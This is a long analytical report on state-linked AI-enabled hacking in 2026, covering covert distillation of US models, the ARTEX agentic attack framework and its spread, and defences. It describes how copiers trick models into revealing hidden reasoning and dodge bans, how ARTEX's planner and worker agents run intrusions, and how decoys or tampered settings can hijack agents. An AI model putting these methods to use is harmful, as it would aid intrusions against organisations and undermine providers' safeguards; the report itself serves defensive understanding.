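A state can acquire much of what a model can do without breaking into the laboratory that made it. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. The agencies say the companies collected millions of answers from the models through ordinary access and trained their own models on those answers. Two days later Anthropic published its own account, naming seven Chinese laboratories.

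### How distillation works

Distillation is a standard training method in which a weaker "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Laboratories use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it covertly and in bulk to a competitor's model. Such a campaign has roughly five steps:

1. The copier gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories go through resellers called "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or login keys.
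2. The copier sends the teacher a huge number of tasks in the areas it wants to improve, such as coding.
3. It records the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them. Reasoning is worth more because it teaches the student a method, so providers hide or summarise it, and copiers try to trick the model into writing it out.
4. It throws out the bad recordings, sometimes by having the teacher grade them.
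5. It trains the student on the rest.

In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one word fragment at a time. Its error on each fragment is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment the teacher wrote, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error. A probability of 0.9 means an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 means an error of about 2.3. The copier can also use the teacher to score the student's own attempts at a task, as DeepSeek did with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026).

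Copying a model's abilities this way requires no break-in or theft of weights, because the copier uses answers that the provider sells. Even a laboratory at RAND's highest security level would be exposed as long as it had customers. The warning signs are in the pattern of requests. Anthropic's example is a harmless-looking request for careful data analysis that arrives in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

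### The advisory of 8 September

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (GLM) have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also allege that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. The companies allegedly reach the models directly and through cloud providers, aggregators that hide who the user is, and transfer stations. According to the agencies, they also share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

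The agencies write that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered it, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies therefore describe copying by companies, which their government may tolerate. The copying still matters for state hacking, because a government can use whatever its companies build, and anyone can download the models they publish.

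Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have copied GPT-5 for later updates of V3, but then the dates would be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI itself released publicly. These problems do not refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists to determine which models were used to train which.

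The agencies recommend three immediate measures for American AI companies. The companies should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that use their full allowance at once. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. They should also share what they see with one another, with cloud platforms and with aggregators.

Altering answers is the most contentious of these measures. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest shallower reasoning or changes of style, and advise against telling the customer, who might then find another route. They make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, who should be told about any change. But a provider has to recognise them, and heavy automated use by a security firm can look like copying. If a provider mistook an evaluator for a copier and weakened its answers, a dangerous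 model could look safer than it is.

Sharing information would require competitors to cooperate, and the agencies do not specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. The White House had already promised help with coordination in an April memo by its technology chief, Michael Kratsios (covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Commentators at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, were "underwhelmed" by the memo's measures.

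### Anthropic's count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five of its seven laboratories. It leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers |
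| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same to some customers who used outside coding tools |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought records of other people's conversations with Claude |
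| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reseller through a shell company |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with the 16 million from three laboratories that Anthropic reported in February. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but Anthropic's defences had not stopped the copying. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

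A copier is harder to catch when each of its accounts sends few requests. On Alibaba's busiest day, its roughly 3,500 accounts sent an average of about 850 requests each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot at one point relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or five or six a day per account. That looks like normal use, so a provider can catch it only by working out that the accounts belong together. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation before it acts. It also hides more of Claude's reasoning and requires some users to prove their identity.

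Other providers have similar weaknesses. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers had found a flaw at OpenAI that could make distillation cheaper.

Anthropic and the agencies disagree about one important case, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported a similar accusation from the Trump administration in July. Anthropic says the campaigns it traced targeted its weaker Opus models, and its only case involving Fable appears to be Z.ai's. Moonshot also had little time to copy Fable 5, which was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July. MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so fast copying is possible,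 but 18 days of access could have affected only the end of Kimi K3's training.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the accusation. It also has the request logs, and in February it traced some accounts to named researchers and senior staff. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected the September advisory's accusations as groundless and stigmatising, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). China's embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*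 mentions that OpenAI has made a similar complaint about the use of model outputs by xAI, an American competitor.

The relayed requests gave Anthropic, an American company, data from governments that trusted Chinese models. A user whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked Kimi to analyse footage of one person's movements, and Moonshot passed the request and the footage to Claude. DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database in the same way.

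### How much hacking ability passes to the copy

Z.ai's campaign is the clearest attempt to copy hacking ability specifically. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public databases of software flaws into practice challenges and collected solutions from the best model of another American laboratory. Claude Opus 4.6 mainly graded the results. The researchers had tried Fable first, but its hacking safeguards spoiled so many answers that they switched to models they judged to have weaker safeguards. So a safeguard against misuse can also protect against copying, though the copier may only switch to a competitor's model.

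Anthropic says its research shows that a distilled model can also gain dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject. Anthropic gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the company attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general skill with code.

The best outside measurements are of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June. The security firm Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond, and nobody has proved the claim. The scores below, in percent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

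| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits for browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

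GLM-5.2 keeps up on self-contained questions but falls behind on long tasks. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were its teachers, it gained a little over half of their ability to build exploits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models sometimes lack "the generalization magic juice" of closed ones. One possible reason is that a student model mostly sees its teacher's successful work and gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, which matters more on longer tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits.

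However, Chinese laboratories also have less computing power, which could produce the same pattern. Separating the two causes would require training the same student model with and without the teacher model's answers, and no such experiment for hacking is public.

The table also makes the American models look more useful to an attacker than they are, because CAISI switched off their outer safeguards to measure what they could do. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. Attackers who run the model themselves can remove the remaining refusals.

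| | Stolen weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | All of the original's | Part of it, probably less on long hacking tasks |
| Models within reach | Any that the thief can get at, including unreleased ones | Only those that answer the copier's questions |
| Safeguards | Refusal training comes with the weights, but outer classifiers do not | Neither, unless the copier adds its own |
| Further cost | Computing power to run the model | Collecting answers and training a student |
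| Signs the owner might notice | An intrusion or an unusual outflow of data | Patterns across many accounts |

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot buy. A state could try through a partner's login, but millions of requests would stand out among so few users.

### Whether a state still needs to steal

The gap between open-weight and closed models determines how much a thief gains. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's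 internal tests.

AISI based its estimate on only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders, and did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities. It also warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI counted from release dates, but a laboratory's strongest model, which a thief would want most, may be unreleased.

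AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it got six steps further on average through the 32-step attack than GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes judged it able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. AISI had said almost the same about Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic was refusing to sell that model to the public. Kimi K3 was much further behind on browser exploits, scoring 32.2 percent while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

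For many operations, then, a state has little reason to steal weights. It can download a model a few months old, run it where no provider can see the requests, and remove the refusals. Such a model is also cheap to use. At list prices, a full attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. State-sponsored Chinese groups already mostly use DeepSeek. Free scaffolds are available too. According to Lee, intruders who took more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwanese government systems in July had built their tool from two such scaffolds, though investigators could not tell which model it used.

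A private copy also protects an operation from a ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and Anthropic linked him to the country's state security service. According to unwire.hk, the finished system runs on local models, so closing his account did not affect it.

But state-backed groups still use closed models when they can get them. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, used Claude at nearly every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rewrote the malware until they did not. The group could have avoided Anthropic's monitoring by using an open-weight model. Its choice of Claude despite that risk suggests that it found the closed model better or easier to use. If so, a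 stolen copy that nobody could monitor would be more useful to it than either an open-weight model or monitored access to Claude.

A few months' lead also matters more when models improve quickly. If the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every d months, a model m months behind is limited to tasks 2^(m/d) times shorter. With the eight-month doubling time that Ee and colleagues used for hacking, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter. With a doubling time of four months, it means tasks 2 to 3.4 times shorter. The lag may not matter to a state trying to get into an ordinary company, but it probably would to one looking for new flaws in a major browser. That state would also want to find the flaws before defenders who have restricted access find and repair them.

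Stolen weights therefore lose value quickly. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. One candidate is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described GLM-5.3 as close to American models, but AISI and CAISI had not tested it when they published their July assessments.

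The short lead also makes delaying a theft a more useful defence. In RAND's example, a limit stretches the theft to 100 days, which would use up half to four-fifths of the lead even if nobody noticed the thief. The limit would help less against an intruder who stays in the network, because he can start stealing the next model as soon as the laboratory has trained it.

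## Autumn 2026: state groups adopt the open-source tool ARTEX

A model that a state has stolen, distilled or downloaded still needs a scaffold before it can break into anything. On 26 July 2026, a Chinese engineer using the name Autumn-27 published one called ARTEX on GitHub, intending it for authorised penetration testing. By late November, Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state-backed groups using it. In December, American officials told The New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used it against the FBI.

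### What the engineer published

*ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) attributes the release date to Censys, a company that scans the internet. The Wall Street Journal identified the author as Li Puhua, a cybersecurity engineer. In a statement on GitHub, the author described ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and authorised security testing. The same account had already published ScopeSentry, a program for scanning an organisation's systems that more than 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked. This looks like the record of a working security engineer. The developer of HexStrike-AI, the free tool that state-linked hackers began using in 2025, also appeared to be one.

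ARTEX has no connection to ARTEMIS, the university test agent with the similar name, but the two work in much the same way. ARTEX contains no model of its own. The user plugs in almost any model, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, and types a goal in plain language. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* describes the next steps, based on Microsoft's analysis:

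1. A goals model divides the job into objectives that the software can check.
2. A planner chooses tasks from what the agents have learned about the target.
3. Workers carry out the tasks with ordinary penetration-testing tools, and the user can add others.
4. A reporter sends the user an account of the attack, with proof that it works and the steps to repeat it.

The planner and workers share a written record, which *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes as two linked graphs. The asset graph maps the target's domains, servers and services. The exploration graph holds every goal, step and weakness so far, linked to the machines concerned. The planner reads the exploration graph, keeps a to-do list and hands out a task only when the steps before it have succeeded. Each worker adds its results to both graphs, which restarts the planner, and the cycle repeats until the agents reach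 the goal.

The record sits in a database outside the model, so a long attack does not depend on the size of the model's working memory. Several agents can use the record at once, but @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* reports that Google's investigators found errors suggesting that ARTEX's agents had overwritten one another's work during a break-in. The agents rewrote their scripts and tried again.

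### Withdrawal after ten weeks

The FBI dates malicious use to "at least August", so attackers took up the tool within about five weeks. On 8 October Autumn-27 posted the GitHub statement, denying any connection with the attacks and announcing that the project would get no more updates and become closed source. The public copy disappeared at about the same time. It is unclear whether the author deleted the code or only hid it, because GitHub shows the same page in both cases.

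By then the author could no longer withdraw ARTEX. Its open-source licence let anyone copy, change and share the code. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) cites a count by the monitoring company Datadog of more than 12,000 forks, which are full copies that GitHub users can make with one click. The count seems high compared with the 1,500 to 2,000 bookmarks that Censys estimated, because popular projects usually have more bookmarks than forks. Automated accounts may have made many of the copies.

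ARTEX was still available in many versions after its withdrawal. One fork is presented as a maintained continuation of the original, and another is an English translation. ReversingLabs, a software security company, sorted 184 samples into 11 families, some with new names and some disguised behind innocuous page titles. By late November another company, Infrawatch, had found more than 130 variants. It also saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, a month after the withdrawal.

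Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling access to an edition called ARTEX Pro. ThreatBook says the tool began as a personal project of one of its engineers. The October announcement about closed source would fit a plan to sell the tool, but no public evidence shows that such a plan existed then. A seller can check its customers, as the maker of Cobalt Strike did, but anyone who already had a free copy of ARTEX did not need to buy one.

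State-backed groups copied a published tool, which North Korean groups could do as easily as Chinese ones. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, and nothing public suggests that the Chinese government ordered or paid for the tool's development, so the case doesn't look like a government commandeering research in its own country.

### The state-backed users

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups. Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon and Storm-0940 are Chinese, and Microsoft calls Storm-0940 "a China-state aligned actor". Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Infosecurity Magazine lists the sixth group, Storm-3358, as Chinese too, but Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) calls it financially motivated. It reportedly works from Cambodia.

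According to Microsoft, the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and breaking into web applications. Salt Typhoon was already skilled at such work. By December 2024 it had compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies and intercepted the calls and texts of people in government and politics. ARTEX lets a group like that carry out more attacks with the same number of staff, an attraction Ee and colleagues had predicted in March.

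Storm-0940 is the best-documented state-backed user of ARTEX. In October it compromised the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, which makes software that IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. It then tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. In another operation it guessed passwords in bulk, failing more than 151,000 times in total and up to 2,900 times a minute.

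Criminals also used ARTEX. The table combines the main cases from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

| User | Link to a state | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Aligned with the Chinese state, according to Microsoft | ConnectWise, then over 2,250 organisations downstream | At least 162 organisations compromised, according to the security firm Huntress |
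| Vapor Panda | Chinese espionage group, according to the security firm CrowdStrike | Over 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | None established | Three South Korean banks: Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A gang in South Korea, seven arrested | None reported | Over 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |

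The known success rates are low, at about 7 percent for the ConnectWise customers and under 5 percent for Vapor Panda. Both are minimums because some victims may not have noticed the break-in. Nine break-ins among 200 organisations would still be a good result for a spy agency using agents, because failed attempts take far less human effort than they would for a team attacking by hand.

The South Korean gang took far more records than any state-backed group in the table. But the number of records stolen is a poor measure of espionage, since one official's correspondence may be more useful to an intelligence service than a million bank customers' addresses.

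### How fast the attacks went

Most accounts of ARTEX repeat the claim that intruders gained administrator-level access in under three hours. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes it from the FBI's alert of 13 November, but the FBI took it from Microsoft. Canadian officials have also described cases that took less than three hours, and Google gives similar figures for a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's.

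| What the attackers did | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From a search of public code for secrets to data theft from a cloud vault | 5 minutes |
| From the first stolen account to deep access, fastest case | 15 minutes |
| From the first stolen account to deep access, usual case | About 4 hours |
| From choosing the target to privileged access, Storm-0940 | Under 3 hours |
| Moving through about ten cloud accounts before anyone noticed, in a case involving the security company Barracuda | 44 hours |

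CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders in 2024 took about 48 minutes on average to get from the first machine to a second. ARTEX's three hours covers a different stage, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that skilled people could already move about as fast as ARTEX inside one network, but they couldn't do it in hundreds of networks at once.

The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks. This is likely true, because the user only types a goal. But the named state groups were already skilled, and it is unclear how much the South Korean gang knew about hacking before it found the tool.

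Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX. In early November, Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the tool, open to the internet. This is good evidence that ARTEX spread widely, but it doesn't show how many attackers use it, because some consoles probably belonged to honest testers and a careful intruder would not leave one where a scanner could find it.

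### Cheap models and stolen keys

The FBI found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, on the installations that attackers controlled. It said this was because the models are capable and fairly cheap and have no "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". In 2025, GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude by claiming to do penetration testing, but attackers need hardly any effort to get DeepSeek's models to comply.

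ARTEX works with American as well as Chinese models, and the attacker who hit the South Korean banks combined it with Claude Code agents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models, but the FBI's evidence doesn't show that.

Amazon found several groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal the keys that customers use to reach commercial AI models. The groups searched for more keys using computing charged to the stolen ones, so they did not pay for their models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes similar thefts in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Thieves resell this access on underground markets.

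Stolen keys weaken the account bans that Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on since 2024. The account belongs to the victim, so identity checks at sign-up do not help, and when the provider closes it, the thief moves on to another stolen key. If the victim has passed the provider's vetting for security work, the key may also give the thief looser safeguards.

### The breaches of American agencies

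On 1 December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, disclosed that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) does not name the victims or any country. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson would not say how many incidents there were. In the preceding weeks, the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA and the FBI had all disclosed breaches, but nobody has shown that AI tools were involved in all of them.

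Three days later The New York Times linked some of these breaches to China, citing American officials. Their confidence varied from case to case.

| System | Who was responsible | Link to ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified system for analysing open sources, used by the CIA and other spy agencies | Officials "quite confident" that the hackers were affiliated with China | Apparent use, from press reports |
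| The FBI's National Crime Information Center, a crime database | Hackers linked to China suspected | Likely, according to officials |
| Agriculture Department systems | Hackers linked to China suspected | Suspected |

The wording in the first row comes from Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which also reports the officials' view of the FBI database. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* had linked the spy agencies' breach to ARTEX a little earlier, when the attackers were still unidentified. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) notes that some of the intrusions remain unconfirmed.

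The public can check little of the evidence, because the officials were anonymous and nobody has published technical proof. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI's alert of 13 November did not connect ARTEX with the agency breaches, and that Microsoft's work on Storm-0940 does not establish that this group was responsible. Finding ARTEX on a network is also weak evidence of who put it there, since criminals and the spies of at least two countries use copies of the same code. A state can therefore deny an operation more easily if it uses ARTEX instead of custom-built malware.

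CISA's statement makes the newspaper report more believable, because a named agency confirms that such tools were used against federal networks.

Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that officials and specialists found the cluster of simultaneous breaches unusual and believed AI was making it much easier for Chinese hackers to get in. But ARTEX floods its targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities, so many unrelated users working at the same time could also explain the cluster. The attribution to China is therefore reasonable for the spy agencies' system and much less certain for the rest.

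The extent of the damage is unclear. A US official told the Associated Press that the breach at the spy agencies was over and had involved no classified information. Investigators had not established whether the hackers took anything especially sensitive from the other systems.

China rejected the accusation. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington as saying that China opposes hacking and the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China". President Trump played the matter down, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, described the breaches as "a call to action" and wanted the government to rebuild CISA. The agency had lost many staff to job cuts and had gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

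### Attackers who lost control of their own tools

On 6 November the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that somebody had added a backdoor to a ready-to-run ARTEX package on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software. The backdoor gave outsiders control of the computer running the package, which users had downloaded about 9,000 times. Between 2 and 4 November, 62 ARTEX installations visible on the internet were running the tampered version, roughly 4 percent of those Censys had found.

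Whoever controls that computer can read the agents' findings, use any passwords they have collected and give them new orders, which would be a capture. An intelligence service could use the backdoor to take over other people's break-ins, and the victims' logs would point to the original intruder. Honest penetration testers who installed the package put their clients at the same risk. The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor, and it is not known who planted it.

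From 3 October to 5 November, Amazon's decoy servers, some of which imitated popular AI model services, received requests from other users' ARTEX agents that contained the records of live campaigns. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so an agent has to include its notes in each new one. From these notes, Amazon learned of the key thefts and of a separate campaign that used deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

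Amazon's result also bears on an argument from March. Ee and colleagues doubted that defenders could hijack an unknown agent through planted instructions, partly because they would have to guess where it would look. These agents came to the decoys on their own. A defender could capture such an agent by having a decoy answer in the model's place and influence what the agent did next. This would be risky, because the agent might be inside a third party's network at the time, and the defender could be responsible for what it did there.

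State-backed groups have begun to misuse other people's agents as well. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, altered the settings of Claude Code at cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. When an employee next started the coding agent, it downloaded a backdoor. The attack relied on employees regularly opening a program they trusted, and did not require the hackers to steer the model.

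In these cases, outsiders tampered with the software around the model or posed as the model service. T Y and Nath had warned about a different kind of capture, in which text from a hostile network misleads the model. Training the model better would not stop the tampering or the impersonation. Users would have to check where their scaffold came from, protect its settings and restrict which servers it may contact.

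### Detecting a noisy intruder

By default, ARTEX does not conceal its activity. According to Microsoft, its bursts of varied requests, rapid retries and quick moves between attack stages stand out in a victim's logs. Google recorded 27 operations in 23 seconds as the agents checked what a stolen cloud account could do. In another case, the intruders sent a test message to more than 1,300 of the victim's employees through the company's own notification system.

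Defenders can't rely on fixed signatures, such as a known internet address or a distinctive label in the tool's traffic, because users can easily change them and the variants differ. The tool's behaviour is harder to disguise, and Google has added rules to its security products that look for the pattern and volume of ARTEX's activity. An independent researcher has also released free detection rules.

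Decoys are also promising. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects such tools to run into fake systems and tripwires because they try almost everything they find. Early experiments on decoys are consistent with this.

Acting on the alarm in time is harder. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline "can still take an hour". That is fast enough to interrupt the usual four-hour intrusion but too slow for the fastest, which took 15 minutes. CISA advises organisations to choose in advance who may act and to test the containment steps, so that nobody has to debate them during an attack. In the Barracuda case, though, nobody noticed for 44 hours. A noisy attack is easier to detect only if someone is monitoring the system,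 and a small utility may have no one to read its logs at night.

Roth therefore recommends leaving attackers less to find, which he calls "defensive minimalism". Skilled human hackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so an obscure company could hope that nobody would study its old applications or forgotten web pages. Agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can examine all of them. Roth thinks companies should keep an open service, plug-in, supplier connection or long-lived password only if they have a good reason to.

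Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* summarises a Cloud Security Alliance briefing that reached much the same conclusion. The Alliance published it after an emergency session of more than 800 security chiefs, along with researchers and incident responders. In the participants' experience, attackers got in through forgotten or acquired systems, exposed sign-up and password-reset pages, suppliers' weaknesses, and keys left in public code. The briefing also warned that logging and other defensive software can slow down or fail under the load of attack traffic. Fastly sells protection against such traffic, but the advice to start by retiring unneeded services costs nothing and doesn't help its sales.

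CISA recommends conventional defenses: fixing flaws promptly, using phishing-resistant logins, giving accounts only the permissions they need, and dividing the network to limit where an intruder can go. Such defenses have worked against ARTEX. Google saw it fail in some cases because a stolen account lacked the necessary permissions, and in others security software blocked it from spreading.

ARTEX intrusions are unlikely to stay this easy to detect. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed" and warned that later ones may be built to hide. Because ARTEX is open source, users can already slow it down to make it harder to detect, and spies who want to stay in a network for years have a strong reason to do so. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because investigators are most likely to find the intrusions that are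 easiest to detect. A state group that had already made its copy stealthier would be missing from all of these figures.

### How close the attacks came to full autonomy

In September, Google had not seen attackers run fully autonomous operations from start to finish, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google reported the first case of attackers finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved. Its evidence was an exposed server running a tool called exploit_agent. The tool compares a web application's code before and after a patch to identify the flaw, then writes and launches an attack.

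This achievement is limited, because the targets had not yet installed the patches and the flaws were already public, as they were for the GPT-4 agent that Kang and his co-authors tested in 2024. The change since then is that somebody has run such an agent against real organisations. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and comments in one file were in Russian, but nothing links the tool to a state.

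Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports Google's forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks will emerge within three to six months, between about mid-February and mid-May 2027. This forecast and Ee and colleagues' estimate of 2028 to 2030 could both be right, because the later estimate was for HACCAs, which have to meet a higher standard. Google sells defences against these attacks, which is a reason for caution about its timing, but not about the case it found.

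### Did publishing ARTEX do more harm than good?

The strongest defence of ARTEX's author is that the tool contained nothing new. Microsoft and CISA agree that it uses existing techniques against existing weaknesses, and John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". Attackers could also have used another tool, and CISA lists Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI alongside ARTEX. ARTEX was public for less than a week of July, and the intruders who took personnel records from Taiwanese government systems that month had built their tool from two free scaffolds.

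A capable state may not need these tools, because it could build its own. Google found one Chinese group building an automated framework, probably for espionage, and in September it reported that another group had used Gemini to design one before Google disabled the group's accounts. Amazon believes that Chinese hackers used Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaching several Asian universities. If that is right, the claim that these tools exploit only known weaknesses no longer holds for Cairn.

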